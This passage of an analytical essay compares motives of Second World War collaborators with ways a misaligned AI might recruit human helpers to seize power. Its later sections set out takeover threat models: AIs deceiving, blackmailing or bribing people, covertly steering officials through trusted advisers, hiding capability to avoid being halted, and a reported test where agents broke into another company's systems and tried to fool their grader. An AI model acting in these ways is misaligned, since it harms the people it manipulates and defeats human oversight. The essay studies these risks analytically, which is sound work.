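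Party members were also the easiest people for recruiters to reach, so their share of the volunteers overstates how much belief alone led people to enlist. Some volunteers were not Nazis. C. P. Kryssing, the first commander of the Danish volunteer corps, was a career officer who wanted to fight communism. The SS removed him in 1942 because he was not committed enough to Nazism.

Other collaborators wanted to use the occupier against domestic opponents, as the French right did against the left, according to Kocher and colleagues. Neighbours did the same on a smaller scale. Someone who wanted a rival's flat or shop could write to the police and report him, and the police could act on the letter even if they had no stake in the quarrel.

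The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas treats such denunciations as an exchange. The armed side gets information it could not collect itself, and the informer gets someone else to do the violence. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006), he cites an estimate that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action. Some of the betrayers were agents from the start, but others talked under torture or to save their families, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people informed willingly.

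### Pétain's soldiers at Verdun

Loyalty to a person is especially hard to separate from other motives, because someone who followed Pétain in 1940 might have agreed with him anyway. In *Heroes and Villains* (2023), the economists Julia Cagé, Anna Dagorret, Pauline Grosjean and Saumitra Jha tried to isolate loyalty using an accident of the First World War.

During the battle of Verdun, which lasted most of 1916, the French army rotated regiments in and out to spare its soldiers. Pétain commanded there directly only from 26 February to 1 May, so whether a regiment served under him or a later general depended largely on when its turn came. Each regiment had a home recruiting area, which let the economists link each of France's roughly 35,000 municipalities to a regiment. About 93 percent had a regiment that fought at Verdun, and about 57 percent had one that fought there under Pétain.

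If the timing was close to arbitrary, the two groups of towns should have been alike before the war. They voted similarly in 1914 and later lost similar shares of their men. The online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* also compares them on features such as weather, altitude and early industry.

For the outcome, the economists used a French intelligence file from the end of the Second World War with the names of 95,314 alleged collaborators. It includes members of fascist parties, volunteers for the German forces and members of paramilitary groups such as the Milice. Towns whose regiments had served at Verdun under Pétain had 7 to 9 percent more collaborators per inhabitant than similar towns in the same department. (The article also gives the effect as about 0.6 extra people per town, against an average of 2.4. That would be about 25 percent, so the two figures presumably rest on different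 ways of averaging.)

An earlier version of the paper, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020), found no significant increase in collaboration in towns whose regiments had served under Pétain only before or after Verdun. It also found none in towns whose regiments had fought at Verdun after he left direct command, or on the Marne or the Somme. Neither serving under Pétain nor fighting in a famous battle was enough by itself to increase collaboration.

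Cagé and colleagues conclude that Pétain and the veterans who had fought under him strengthened each other's influence. Both had a reputation as saviours of France. When Pétain turned against democracy, the veterans made his views respectable in their home towns, including among people who had never served. The shared reputation also made it harder for the veterans to abandon him, because having fought under him would count for less if he was a traitor. They think this is why extra recruits from these towns still joined the Milice and the German forces in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was clearly losing.

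The towns' voting had also diverged between the wars. The published article reports that the left's vote in the Pétain towns was already 11 percent lower in 1919. In 1936 Pétain gave a front-page interview against the left two days before the second round of the parliamentary election. Between the two rounds, a week apart, these towns swung about 7 percentage points from left to right relative to the others.

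French historians attacked both the link between towns and regiments and the list of names. Gelman (2024) summarises the dispute from a statistician's point of view in *Heroes and villains*. The historians pointed out that heavy losses had thoroughly mixed the regiments by 1916. They looked up young infantrymen recruited at Châteauroux who had died by the end of that year, and only 10 percent had been in the local regiment when they died. The list attributes only 9,403 names to the Parti populaire français, a fascist party that had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members. The list's origin is also unclear, and someone may have edited it.

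The economists replied that mixing the regiments would make them underestimate the true effect. Gelman accepts that this holds on average if the mixing had nothing to do with later collaboration. But mixing also weakens the signal relative to the noise, so other differences between regions can more easily produce a false result. He worries more about the list, which contains only a fraction of all collaborators, because a town may have more names on it simply because someone kept better records there. He also cites another analyst, David Weakliem, who found the statistical evidence for an effect on collaboration weak at best.

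The economists' reply also raises a problem, because if only a tenth of a town's soldiers were with its regiment, a 7 percent difference across the whole town implies a very large effect on the few families who had a man there. The Châteauroux figure covers only one age group in one town, so the usual share may have been higher. Townspeople may also have taken pride in "their" regiment whoever was serving in it, in which case the result would stand but the explanation would change. The election results are better evidence that something set these towns apart, because they don't depend on the list, but they still depend on the same link between towns and regiments.

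Even taken at face value, the effect is small. A town whose regiment had served under Pétain at Verdun had about 107 collaborators for every 100 in a comparable town. The comparison leaves out any influence Pétain had on all towns alike, so Cagé and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. Still, the estimate suggests that shared service explains only a small part of who collaborated.

### Control and sympathy

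Kalyvas, who studies civil wars, including the partisan wars of occupied Europe, doubts that prior sympathies of any kind explain how most people behave. He argues that collaboration follows from control, which a side gains through its soldiers. He says a side controls a place if its soldiers and officials can move about safely day and night. The people there have little choice but to deal with that side, because its enemies can neither protect nor reach them. They pay taxes and provide information whatever they think of their rulers, and observers mistake their obedience for support.

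An American officer described a rice farmer in Hiep Hoa, South Vietnam, who might attend an anti-government rally at midnight, watched by a communist organiser, and vote in a local election the next morning, watched by the government's hamlet chief. The communists would report that 90 percent of villagers actively supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, but neither report would include the farmer's own opinion.

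Kalyvas also warns against assuming that people secretly supported the resistance. In December 1943 Vichy's censors in the Montpellier region read 4,352 private letters that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. The letters may not show what the writers believed, because people who suspected that the police opened their post had good reason to criticise the resistance. Kalyvas's own argument about behaviour in places a regime controls applies to these letters too.

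Kalyvas's argument fits much of western Europe between 1940 and 1942, when Germany faced no armed rival there and most people complied. The Danish strikes of August 1943 are harder to explain, because they spread even in garrison towns once people expected Germany to lose. But they stopped under the state of emergency, as Kalyvas would expect. Control seems to have limited how far people could openly defy the Germans, while expectations about the war affected how close they came to that limit.

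Control also can't explain why one man joined the Waffen-SS and his neighbour, living under the same control, did not. It explains the majority's obedience better than volunteers' choices. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviews research that tests and sometimes challenges Kalyvas's model, most of it about who gets killed and where.

### A decision rule

A simple rule shows how these motives combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A person serves the occupier if

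B + R > p × P

where B is the benefit of serving and R is the cost of refusing. On the other side, p is the chance that the occupier will lose and P is the punishment that would follow. Pay, ideology, personal loyalty and the chance to hurt a rival all raise B. Fear and the wish to keep one's post raise R. The belief that the occupier has already won lowers p.

Suppose people put the chance of a German defeat at 10 percent in 1940 and 60 percent in 1943. An official gains little by serving but would suffer badly for refusing. A volunteer gains more by serving and would lose nothing by staying at home, but he expects a harsher punishment if Germany loses because he chose to join.

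| | B | R | P | 1940 (p = 0.1) | 1943 (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 against 1: serves | 7 against 6: still serves |
| Volunteer | 3 | 0 | 20 | 3 against 2: joins | 3 against 12: stays out |

New volunteers should therefore stop coming forward first, while officials stay in their posts. But in 1943 staying is only slightly better for the official than refusing, and only if nobody else refuses.

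An occupier can imprison one official who refuses but not half the ministry, so the expected penalty for refusing falls as more people do it. Suppose it falls in proportion to the share who refuse, from 6 when nobody else does to 3 when half do. In 1943, an official's reasons for serving and refusing are equally strong once one in six has refused. If slightly more refuse, he does better to join them, which lowers the penalty for the next person, and this continues until hardly anyone serves. In 1940, even with half the officials refusing, the comparison would still have been 4 against 1 in favour of serving, so the rest would have stayed.

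The same officials with the same opinions can therefore all serve or all refuse, depending on whether enough of them expect the others to refuse. Since most people hide their views from the occupier, and so from each other, nobody knows how close the tipping point is. The Danish ministers, who had won an election only months earlier, did not foresee the strikes of August 1943. The Norwegian teachers sent their identical letters at about the same time, which helped because no one had to go first.

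The teachers' refusal also shows that the rule leaves out reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with later punishment, such as shame or conscience. They refused in February 1942, a year before the German defeat at Stalingrad, when few people could have been confident that Germany would lose. The rule would fit their refusal, and Paul Didier's in 1941, only if such reasons were added. But then it could fit anyone's choice, and it would be useful only for predicting what happens when its other terms change.

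Someone who has already joined can't undo what he has done, so he weighs the benefit of continuing against only the extra punishment it would bring. If the volunteer of 1940 already expects a punishment of 20 and another year of service would add 2, then in 1943 he compares a benefit of 3 with 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and carries on. He also has a reason to fight harder, since he escapes punishment altogether only if Germany wins.

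Membership in Quisling's party peaked at about 43,000 in November 1943, nine months after the German defeat at Stalingrad. A member who resigned then would have angered the Germans without clearing his name with other Norwegians. The same reasoning may explain part of the late support for Vichy that Cagé and colleagues attribute to loyalty, though it doesn't explain why new recruits joined.

### Investigation and punishment after the war

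Nobody could know in 1940 how severe the punishment for collaborating would be, or even what would count as a crime. In 1941 Denmark's government allowed its army officers to join the volunteer corps and keep their right to return. In 1945 parliament retroactively made service in the German forces a crime, and the courts sent thousands of volunteers to prison.

The table gives approximate totals. The prison rates come from the historian Peter Novick's *The Resistance versus Vichy* (1968).

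| Country | People or cases investigated | Prison sentences per 100,000 inhabitants | Collaborators executed after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 93,000 | 633 | 25 |
| Belgium | 405,000 | 596 | 242 |
| Netherlands | 425,000 | 419 | 40 |
| Denmark | 40,000 (arrested) | 374 | 46 |
| France | over 300,000 | 94 | 1,500 |

These rates are a poor measure of how much people had collaborated. Norway treated membership of Quisling's party as an offence in itself, which made convictions easy. France imprisoned the smallest share of its people but executed the most collaborators. French resisters and crowds also killed suspects themselves, and *Pétain's Gift*, in the Dublin Review of Books, puts official executions at no more than 10 to 15 percent of the number killed in this unofficial purge. With about 1,500 official executions, that implies at least 10,000 unofficial killings, slightly more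 than the roughly 9,000 that historians often give.

De Gaulle wanted a limited purge focused on the worst cases. According to the Dublin Review of Books, the purge mostly spared ordinary civil servants because France, in disarray after the war, could not do without them. The Germans had kept these officials for the same reason. French courts often punished propagandists most harshly, using their own articles and broadcasts as evidence.

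René Bousquet, who had agreed to the police round-ups of 1942, was not tried until 1949. The court sentenced him to five years' loss of civic rights but lifted the sentence at once because he had supposedly helped the resistance. He then had a successful career in banking. In 1991 prosecutors charged him with crimes against humanity, but a gunman killed him two years later, before his trial.

In the decision rule, P was much smaller for many officials than for volunteers. If officials guessed this during the occupation, it would help explain why so many stayed in their jobs even when they expected Germany to lose.

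### The Dutch files and what they leave out

The largest body of evidence on individual collaborators is the Central Archives of the Special Jurisdiction in The Hague. According to Treisman (2025), they hold some 30 million pages on people whom the Dutch authorities investigated after the war. Chronicle.lu's *Dutch Online Archive Identifies Suspected WW2 Nazi Collaborators* puts the number of suspects at about 425,000, nearly one in 20 inhabitants at the time. The project digitising the archive puts it at only about 300,000, on a page published by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war and genocide studies.

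Most of these people never faced a judge. Chronicle.lu reports that a fifth appeared before a court, mostly for lesser offences such as membership of the NSB. DutchNews.nl (2023) instead says that about a fifth were convicted and that some 1,900 spent ten years or more in prison. That is fewer than one in 200 of the 425,000.

The legal limit on public access ended on 1 January 2025, and the National Archives had planned to put the first scanned files online the next day. The Dutch data protection authority warned that this might violate the privacy of living victims and witnesses, so the archives published only an index with the names, birth dates and birthplaces of suspects who had died. NIOD (2025) called the result "worrying and highly undesirable", because anyone could now find a grandfather's name but not what he had done, or whether he had done anything. The archive also contains files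 on people who were falsely accused.

The index is also incomplete. It covers only suspects with a recorded birth date who were born before 1915 or are known to have died, according to Dutch Genealogy's *Source Central Archives for Special Jurisdiction (CABR)*. In early 2025 researchers could search the archive only by the suspect's name, so they could not look up a victim to find out who had betrayed or arrested that person.

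A more basic limitation, which opening the files will not remove, is that courts recorded only what the law treated as collaboration. Joining the NSB was an offence and left a file, but a municipal clerk who had carefully registered Jews in 1941 had usually broken no law that a post-war court would enforce, so he often has no file. As the title of Bakker's study puts it, the persecution of the Jews did not become a subject of the purge of Dutch officials. Counting motives in these files will therefore overstate the share of believers relative to people who were just doing their jobs.

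French trials had a similar gap. Vichy's part in deporting about 75,000 Jews received little attention at Pétain's trial in 1945, according to the historian Julian Jackson, whose book on the trial is reviewed in the Washington Examiner's *What France really surrendered*. Several people involved in prosecuting Pétain had worked for Vichy, often in minor posts, so they had little reason to ask how much ordinary officials had contributed.

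The motives recorded in the files also come mostly from people who were trying to avoid prison. A defendant might say that he had joined for the pay or under pressure, since either sounded better than believing in Nazism, and a neighbour testifying against him might have an old quarrel to settle. People who refused to serve rarely have files, so a researcher can describe the debts, politics and families of those who collaborated but can't tell whether their neighbours who refused were any different.

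## Whether an AI could recruit human intermediaries: the arguments

Most occupiers recruited local people after their armies had arrived. A misaligned AI would begin without an army or territory, on computers that people own and can switch off, so it would need human help before it controlled anything. It would resemble the British envoys in eighteenth-century Hyderabad, who had to offer the Nizam something he wanted before they could make demands of him.

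### Karnofsky's argument

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat all of humanity. His argument relied on the number of AIs, whereas others had described a single superintelligence that outwits everyone or invents new weapons. He assumed that developers would train the first human-level AI around 2036 with 10³⁰ calculations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. On those assumptions, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

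People could still unplug these copies, so the AIs would first need property where nobody could shut them down. Karnofsky thought the AIs could recruit people to provide it by deceiving or threatening them, showing them how to make money, or sincerely promising to treat them better once AIs were in charge. The recruits would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would struggle to detect the AIs behind them. The AIs might also use threats to get help from political leaders or the executives of the companies running them.

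Whole countries might collaborate too. In the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023), Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, describes an AI offering technology and other advantages to countries that work with it.

A person who signs a lease for an AI doesn't need followers, so he needs only one of Robinson's two bargains, the one with the outsider. A president under blackmail needs both bargains, because his signature is useful only while officials and soldiers obey his orders.

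### The premise that AIs coordinate

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept building AIs that coordinated with each other to overthrow humanity. He did not try to show that AIs would want to do this, and critics have mostly attacked the premise.

One objection is that AIs may have different goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of two copies of one model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might accept any flight or they might compete over the destination, and neither could reliably predict what the other would do. Critics add that companies monitor their own AIs and have no reason to let a competitor's AIs inspect them. A worldwide plan would also need something like a general staff with up-to-date information about events.

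Karnofsky replied that the question had no clear answer, but that AIs built by very similar methods could well have more in common with each other than with people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further, arguing that even AIs with conflicting goals could ally without exchanging a message, because each would know how the others think and expect them to reach the same conclusion. The AIs would have to predict each other far better than people can, so this gives little support to an argument about AIs of roughly human ability.

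Some evidence now suggests that AI agents can join in an unauthorised project. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them, a far more limited goal than overthrowing a government. All the agents were also in one company's test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

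Recruiting people depends less on this premise than defeating humanity does. In another version of Karnofsky's scenario, a single AI breaks into some servers, makes a few copies of itself and finds a few helpers. Outsiders see only people renting computers for financial trading.

Helpers don't have to share the AI's goals. *How to Count AIs* describes how a company run by AIs could employ other AIs it did not trust, by giving them narrow permissions and some resources for their own purposes. It could presumably employ people on similar terms. If the AIs came into conflict with one another, each side might want human supporters, so poor coordination among AIs could even increase the demand for recruits.

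### What an AI could offer, and what it would lack

The table takes the motives of historical collaborators and asks what an AI could do with each of them before it had seized power.

| Motive | Historical example | What an AI could offer | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a post | Dutch officials who signed the declaration of descent | Nothing, unless it controlled their superiors | The power to dismiss them |
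| Fear | Antwerp policemen in August 1942 | Blackmail or sabotage | Police and prisons of its own |
| Pay | The Henneicke Column | Money it had made online | A legal identity, so someone else would have to hold the money |
| Ideology | Danish volunteers for the Waffen-SS | Arguments fitted to each recruit | An existing movement |
| Rivalry | The French right | Technology or secrets to use against an opponent | Public authority to punish the opponent |
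| Personal loyalty | Veterans who had served under Pétain | Constant attention and companionship | A shared past |

Officials in Denmark, France and Japan served the occupier on the orders of their own governments. No government would have surrendered to the AI, so the AI could get the same obedience only by secretly controlling someone at the top, whose instructions would look ordinary. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, proposes the heads of AI companies as the first targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and their products reach a huge number of people. But if a chief executive began to give strange orders, the board could dismiss him and engineers could leave.

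The lack of an army matters even more. An AI could threaten to publish someone's secrets, but the victim could go to the police, and the AI could not protect a recruit who was arrested. Under the decision rule for collaborators, refusing would carry little risk and the AI would look likely to lose. Its first recruits would therefore have to be volunteers, whereas occupiers could start with officials who kept going to work.

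Germany found people in every occupied country who already shared some of its ideology, but a misaligned AI might have a goal that no human shares. It could still recruit people by pretending to serve a cause, or a different cause for each recruit. Some people would also support it openly because they thought AIs would govern better or because they hated the existing order.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could back many ambitious people at once, as an investor backs start-ups, and then concentrate on those who made progress. The essay points out that some people already act for chatbots even when doing so seriously harms them. Commenters doubted that this would extend to most people. One argued that evolution has shaped humans for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so AIs may surpass them at persuasion much later than at mathematics. Another had the impression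 that the people most attached to chatbots were rarely the young engineers who would be most useful to an AI. Backing many people also risks exposing the plan, because each one who fails knows something about it and may talk.

### Willing, coerced and unwitting intermediaries

A willing intermediary knows he is serving an AI and chooses to. A coerced one also knows but would stop if the threat ended, and an unwitting one does not know. A person can move between these categories. For example, a trader who believes he works for an investment fund might break the law for it before learning that he is serving an AI, which could then threaten to expose him.

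An AI can give willing recruits difficult work that calls for judgement, but they can also betray the AI. Coerced recruits have a strong reason to report it as soon as they feel safe. Unwitting recruits need neither promises nor threats and can't reveal a plan they have never heard of, but they will do only what seems normal for their job.

Government and military staff who follow software's advice could become unwitting intermediaries without changing their routine. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, imagines a military in which most personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support and has in effect succeeded. Each person believes that the others have accepted the coup, so nobody resists. Humans plot the coup in this scenario, but a misaligned adviser could give the same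 advice without being hacked.

A Danish official in April 1940 could see German soldiers in the street, but an official whose software had come under new control would see the same screen as the day before. *Would more dangerous AI be safer?* predicts that people will check an AI's work less than they would check a person's. Officials using the software would be most likely to notice when its advice changed, much as the women of Oloko reacted when the authorities began to count them as well as the men. If the software kept giving ordinary advice until the critical day, they would have little to notice beforehand. If the AI had been misaligned from the start, there would be no change of control to detect.

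A second AI adviser from another company might expose false advice by contradicting it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, mainly to stop any one company from building in a secret loyalty. This protection fails if the advisers coordinate, and Karnofsky's premise also depends on whether AIs would coordinate.

Even the leader of a coup could be an unwitting intermediary. Forethought notes that someone might seize power using AIs that only pretended to serve him, and rule until they took power for themselves.

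### The promise in two periods

A willing recruit would face the same commitment problem as France after the armistice. He would help while the AI needs people, but his reward would come later, when the AI may be able to replace them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruit would need at least 4 to make up for the effort and risk of helping, and that the AI promises him 10 once it has won. If his work is still worth 15 to the AI by then, and he would stop without payment, the AI gains 5 by paying him. If a machine can do the same work for 1, the AI does better to use the machine and keep the 10. A recruit who foresees this will value the promise at 10 multiplied by the chance that something will still bind the AI to pay, so he should help only if he puts that chance above 40 percent.

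The AI could pay an intermediary in advance, but he could then take the money and go to the police. Small payments for small tasks reduce the risk on both sides. That might work for getting someone to rent a server, but not for getting a general to commit treason, because he can do that only once.

The AI might still keep its promise later, for several reasons. It might need new recruits, who would hear how it had treated the old ones, or an old recruit might be able to damage it. It might value keeping its word even though its other aims were bad. Or breaking the promise might by then hurt its own aims, as turning on Hirohito would have hurt MacArthur's.

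Some writers expect AIs to respect earlier agreements because any AI that helped to rob people might be robbed next by other AIs. Others answer that AIs able to take over together could share what they took among themselves.

### When an AI no longer needs people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines this problem for humanity as a whole. In its model, people and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. People supply labour, institutions and infrastructure, and the AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without these. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

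Mohseni compares the outcome with what humans had before AI, not with what they would have if bargaining failed. But a powerful AI could make failed bargaining worse for humans, for example by outbidding them for land and energy, so they might accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than if AI had never existed.

If the AI does not care about people, a deal can make both sides better off only if

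θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ)

Here xₕ is the share of resources that makes humans as well off as they were before AI, and x̄ is the share that keeps their labour and institutions going. In Mohseni's illustration xₕ is one third and x̄ is 5 percent, so no such deal exists once the AI is two thirds independent. The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, so a very capable AI that needed people would still have a reason to share resources with them.

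Whether the AI gives people enough also depends on its bargaining power. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal if that is more. In an illustration where the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, people become worse off than before when the AI is only about 34 percent independent.

Once the AI is fully independent, people can do better than before only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures this care as alignment α, the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI gives to human welfare. It must be at least

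κxₕ / (κxₕ + b)

where κ is how much the AI can produce towards its own goal with one unit of resources, and b is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With xₕ at one third, the minimum is 0.35 if κ is 1 and 0.98 if κ is 100. The requirement approaches 1, or perfect alignment, only if the AI's use for more resources keeps outgrowing that of humans. If its goals can be satisfied, moderate care may be enough.

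AIs' care for people could also disappear through competition. Mohseni shows that if AIs that keep more resources spread faster, those that give people nothing will displace those that share, unless the expected penalty for selfishness is at least as large as the fraction of resources that a caring AI gives away. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources that the AI loses if detected.

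Mohseni assumes without proof that AIs become less dependent on people as they become more capable. That dependence may not end if people keep finding new tasks that AIs need them for.

Lo and Zhao give another reason an AI might keep depending on people. Copies of an AI share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail together and may need people to restart them. Competition then favours AIs that help people, but only if people restore the helpful ones first and the AIs can't restore themselves. A recruit who knew how to restart the AI's servers would have some bargaining power until the AI could make its own repairs.

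Mohseni also models the commitment problem over two periods. Humans can halt the AI's development after the first period, and they do so if they expect a worse deal in the second. Halting sometimes harms both sides, and a binding promise from the AI would prevent it. But the AI might later outthink whoever enforced the promise, so the best time to secure one is while people still have leverage.

A single recruit is in a weaker position than humanity as a whole, because he can't halt anything by himself. Mohseni finds that when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, competition leaves each with only what it would have had without a deal. Someone who rents servers in his own name is in the same position, because the AI can find another person to do it.

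People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere would do much better. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls the AI's computing supply. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite, they stay better off than before AI until it is 92 percent independent. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is only half independent. The results differ because Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and lose more in a conflict.

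### Recruits who do not look ahead

Many historical collaborators did not plan far ahead. The Dutch bounty hunters did not need a promise about Germany's future conduct, and most officials kept doing their jobs. An AI could likewise pay people for each task and find many who would not ask what would happen to them later.

Even a recruit who thinks ahead might help. If he expects the AI to win with or without him, refusing won't protect him from being discarded. Suppose the AI promises him a reward he values at 10, and he thinks there is a one in twenty chance that it will keep its promise. The promise is then worth 0.5 to him, which is enough if he rates the effort and risk of the task at 0.3. The AI could get help from thousands of people who would all prefer it to lose, because each thinks his own refusal wouldn't matter.

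This reasoning works for small, safe tasks, but not for a general or the head of an AI company, whose help might decide whether the AI wins. If such a person refuses, the AI may not win, so before helping they have to consider what it would do with them after a victory. The commitment problem is therefore most serious for the recruits whose help is most valuable to the AI.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

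Forethought argues that a seizure of power may soon need few human helpers or none. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots and AIs that obeyed one person would remove this protection. After a coup, the new ruler could use them to replace striking workers and his own supporters. Forethought is mainly concerned with human rulers, but a misaligned AI in control of the same machines would need people even less.

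The shortage of personnel that led occupiers to rely on local officials might then disappear. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI if each used no more computing power than a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour now and could cost less than $1 with mass production. A rule of thumb calls for a force of 200,000 in a disordered country of 10 million. Running that many robots around the clock would cost about $32 billion a year at the current price and less than $2 billion at the lower one. Today's robots can't do a soldier's job, so paying the current price would not yet buy an occupying force.

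An AI might also rely less on local officials for their knowledge than human occupiers have. With access to a country's computers, it could read the land register at once and send tax demands from the usual office. It would still lack whatever local clerks knew but had never recorded.

An AI that wanted to replace human workers with machines would first need people to build the machines. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a very persuasive AI would do if it could not yet run civilisation without people. Another answered that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the introduction of robots and take over once they could do the work. In that case, its most important intermediaries would be the people who built and installed the robots. There might be millions of them, and hardly any would know they were working for the AI.

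Forethought does not expect full automation overnight, and it notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. An AI might therefore be able to seize power well before it could replace the people who run power stations and ports. During that period it would be in much the same position as a historical occupier and would need a larger number of people who knew whom they served. The period could be short if robots were already spreading quickly.

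The AI would also have a reason to exaggerate how long it would need human help. Mohseni shows that if people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, the AI gains by hiding its capability, provided that hiding it takes little effort and usually works. The AI would have the same incentive with recruits, who would be more willing to help if they thought it would need them for decades.

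## AI systems that hire, persuade and attract people: the evidence so far

Karnofsky expected AIs to pay some of their human helpers. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, advertise paid jobs for people. Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers.

### Tasks for hire

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the site's 303 public listings on 20 February. Of these, 204 were posted through the ordinary web page, presumably by people, though software could also have used the page. The other 99 came through channels that let software post a task without anyone filling in a form. Of those 99, 52 used a key to the site's programming interface and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

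According to the paper, a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an autonomous AI was hiring, because a person can use a key directly or approve what an AI program does. The paper therefore looks for other signs of automation. Programmatic listings typically appeared four minutes apart, compared with 34 minutes for listings from the web page. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of which was "Claude". Nobody could type the tasks that fast, but an ordinary script could post them without any AI.

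Mehta and Deshkumar call their figure of one third a minimum, because a program can also operate the web page. That minimum applies to automated posting, but the number of AIs that were hiring people on their own initiative could be anywhere from none to more than 99.

The median price was $25 per worker across all the listings except two joke offers of about a million dollars, although the study's abstract gives it as the price of abusive tasks. There were far more applicants than jobs. The median listing drew 29 applications, and posters had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer. The study gives two different totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000.

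Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labeled the poster "human" on 300 of 303 listings, including all 99 posted through programmatic channels.

The authors classed between 35 and 51 listings as possible abuse, depending on the table. These included fraud, impersonation and paid-for attention on social media, but the category was broad enough to include a request to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours, and another to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. Seven simple screening rules would have caught nearly all the listings they objected to, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

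One author also tried the site as a worker, applying for a task that involved following an Instagram page. The author followed the page, sent proof and never heard back. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. Some posters may have closed a listing they no longer needed, but others may have taken the work without paying, which would be the commitment problem over a very small sum.

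More than half of the listings dated from the site's launch week, when curiosity was probably at its highest. Still, the applications show that many people will offer to work for an employer they can't identify, which is how an unwitting intermediary would usually start. This was already true before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found that about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire people, were abusive, a larger share than they found on RentAHuman.

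### Who is liable when an agent hires people

Criminal law tends to protect people who do not know what they are part of. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how this would work, mainly under UK law, when an AI agent does the hiring. A person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else is an "innocent agent". In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

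An AI agent could split a criminal plan into individually legal tasks and give them to different people, none of whom would know enough to be guilty. A worker who suspected a crime and deliberately avoided asking about it might still be liable for wilful ignorance.

In the apple case, the court could convict the husband because he had planned the murder. If a user tells an agent to commit a crime, the user is liable in the same way. But if the user only asks the agent to make money and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, the user did not intend the crime, the developer may not have foreseen it, and the agent is not a legal person.

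Krook works through five scenarios, each with a user, an agent, a developer and a worker. He finds clear liability in one of the 20 outcomes and none in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent. The count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario. Krook invented the scenarios to test the law, so the count isn't evidence of how often such cases would occur.

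If the user has a false identity, the worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook thinks the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. He proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. This might make people more careful about anonymous jobs, but it would do little to deter a worker who saw nothing unusual in the task.

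### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI that needed people to do more than run errands might have to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who argue competitively or professionally. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

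In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers measured the effect against a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

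The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
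| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
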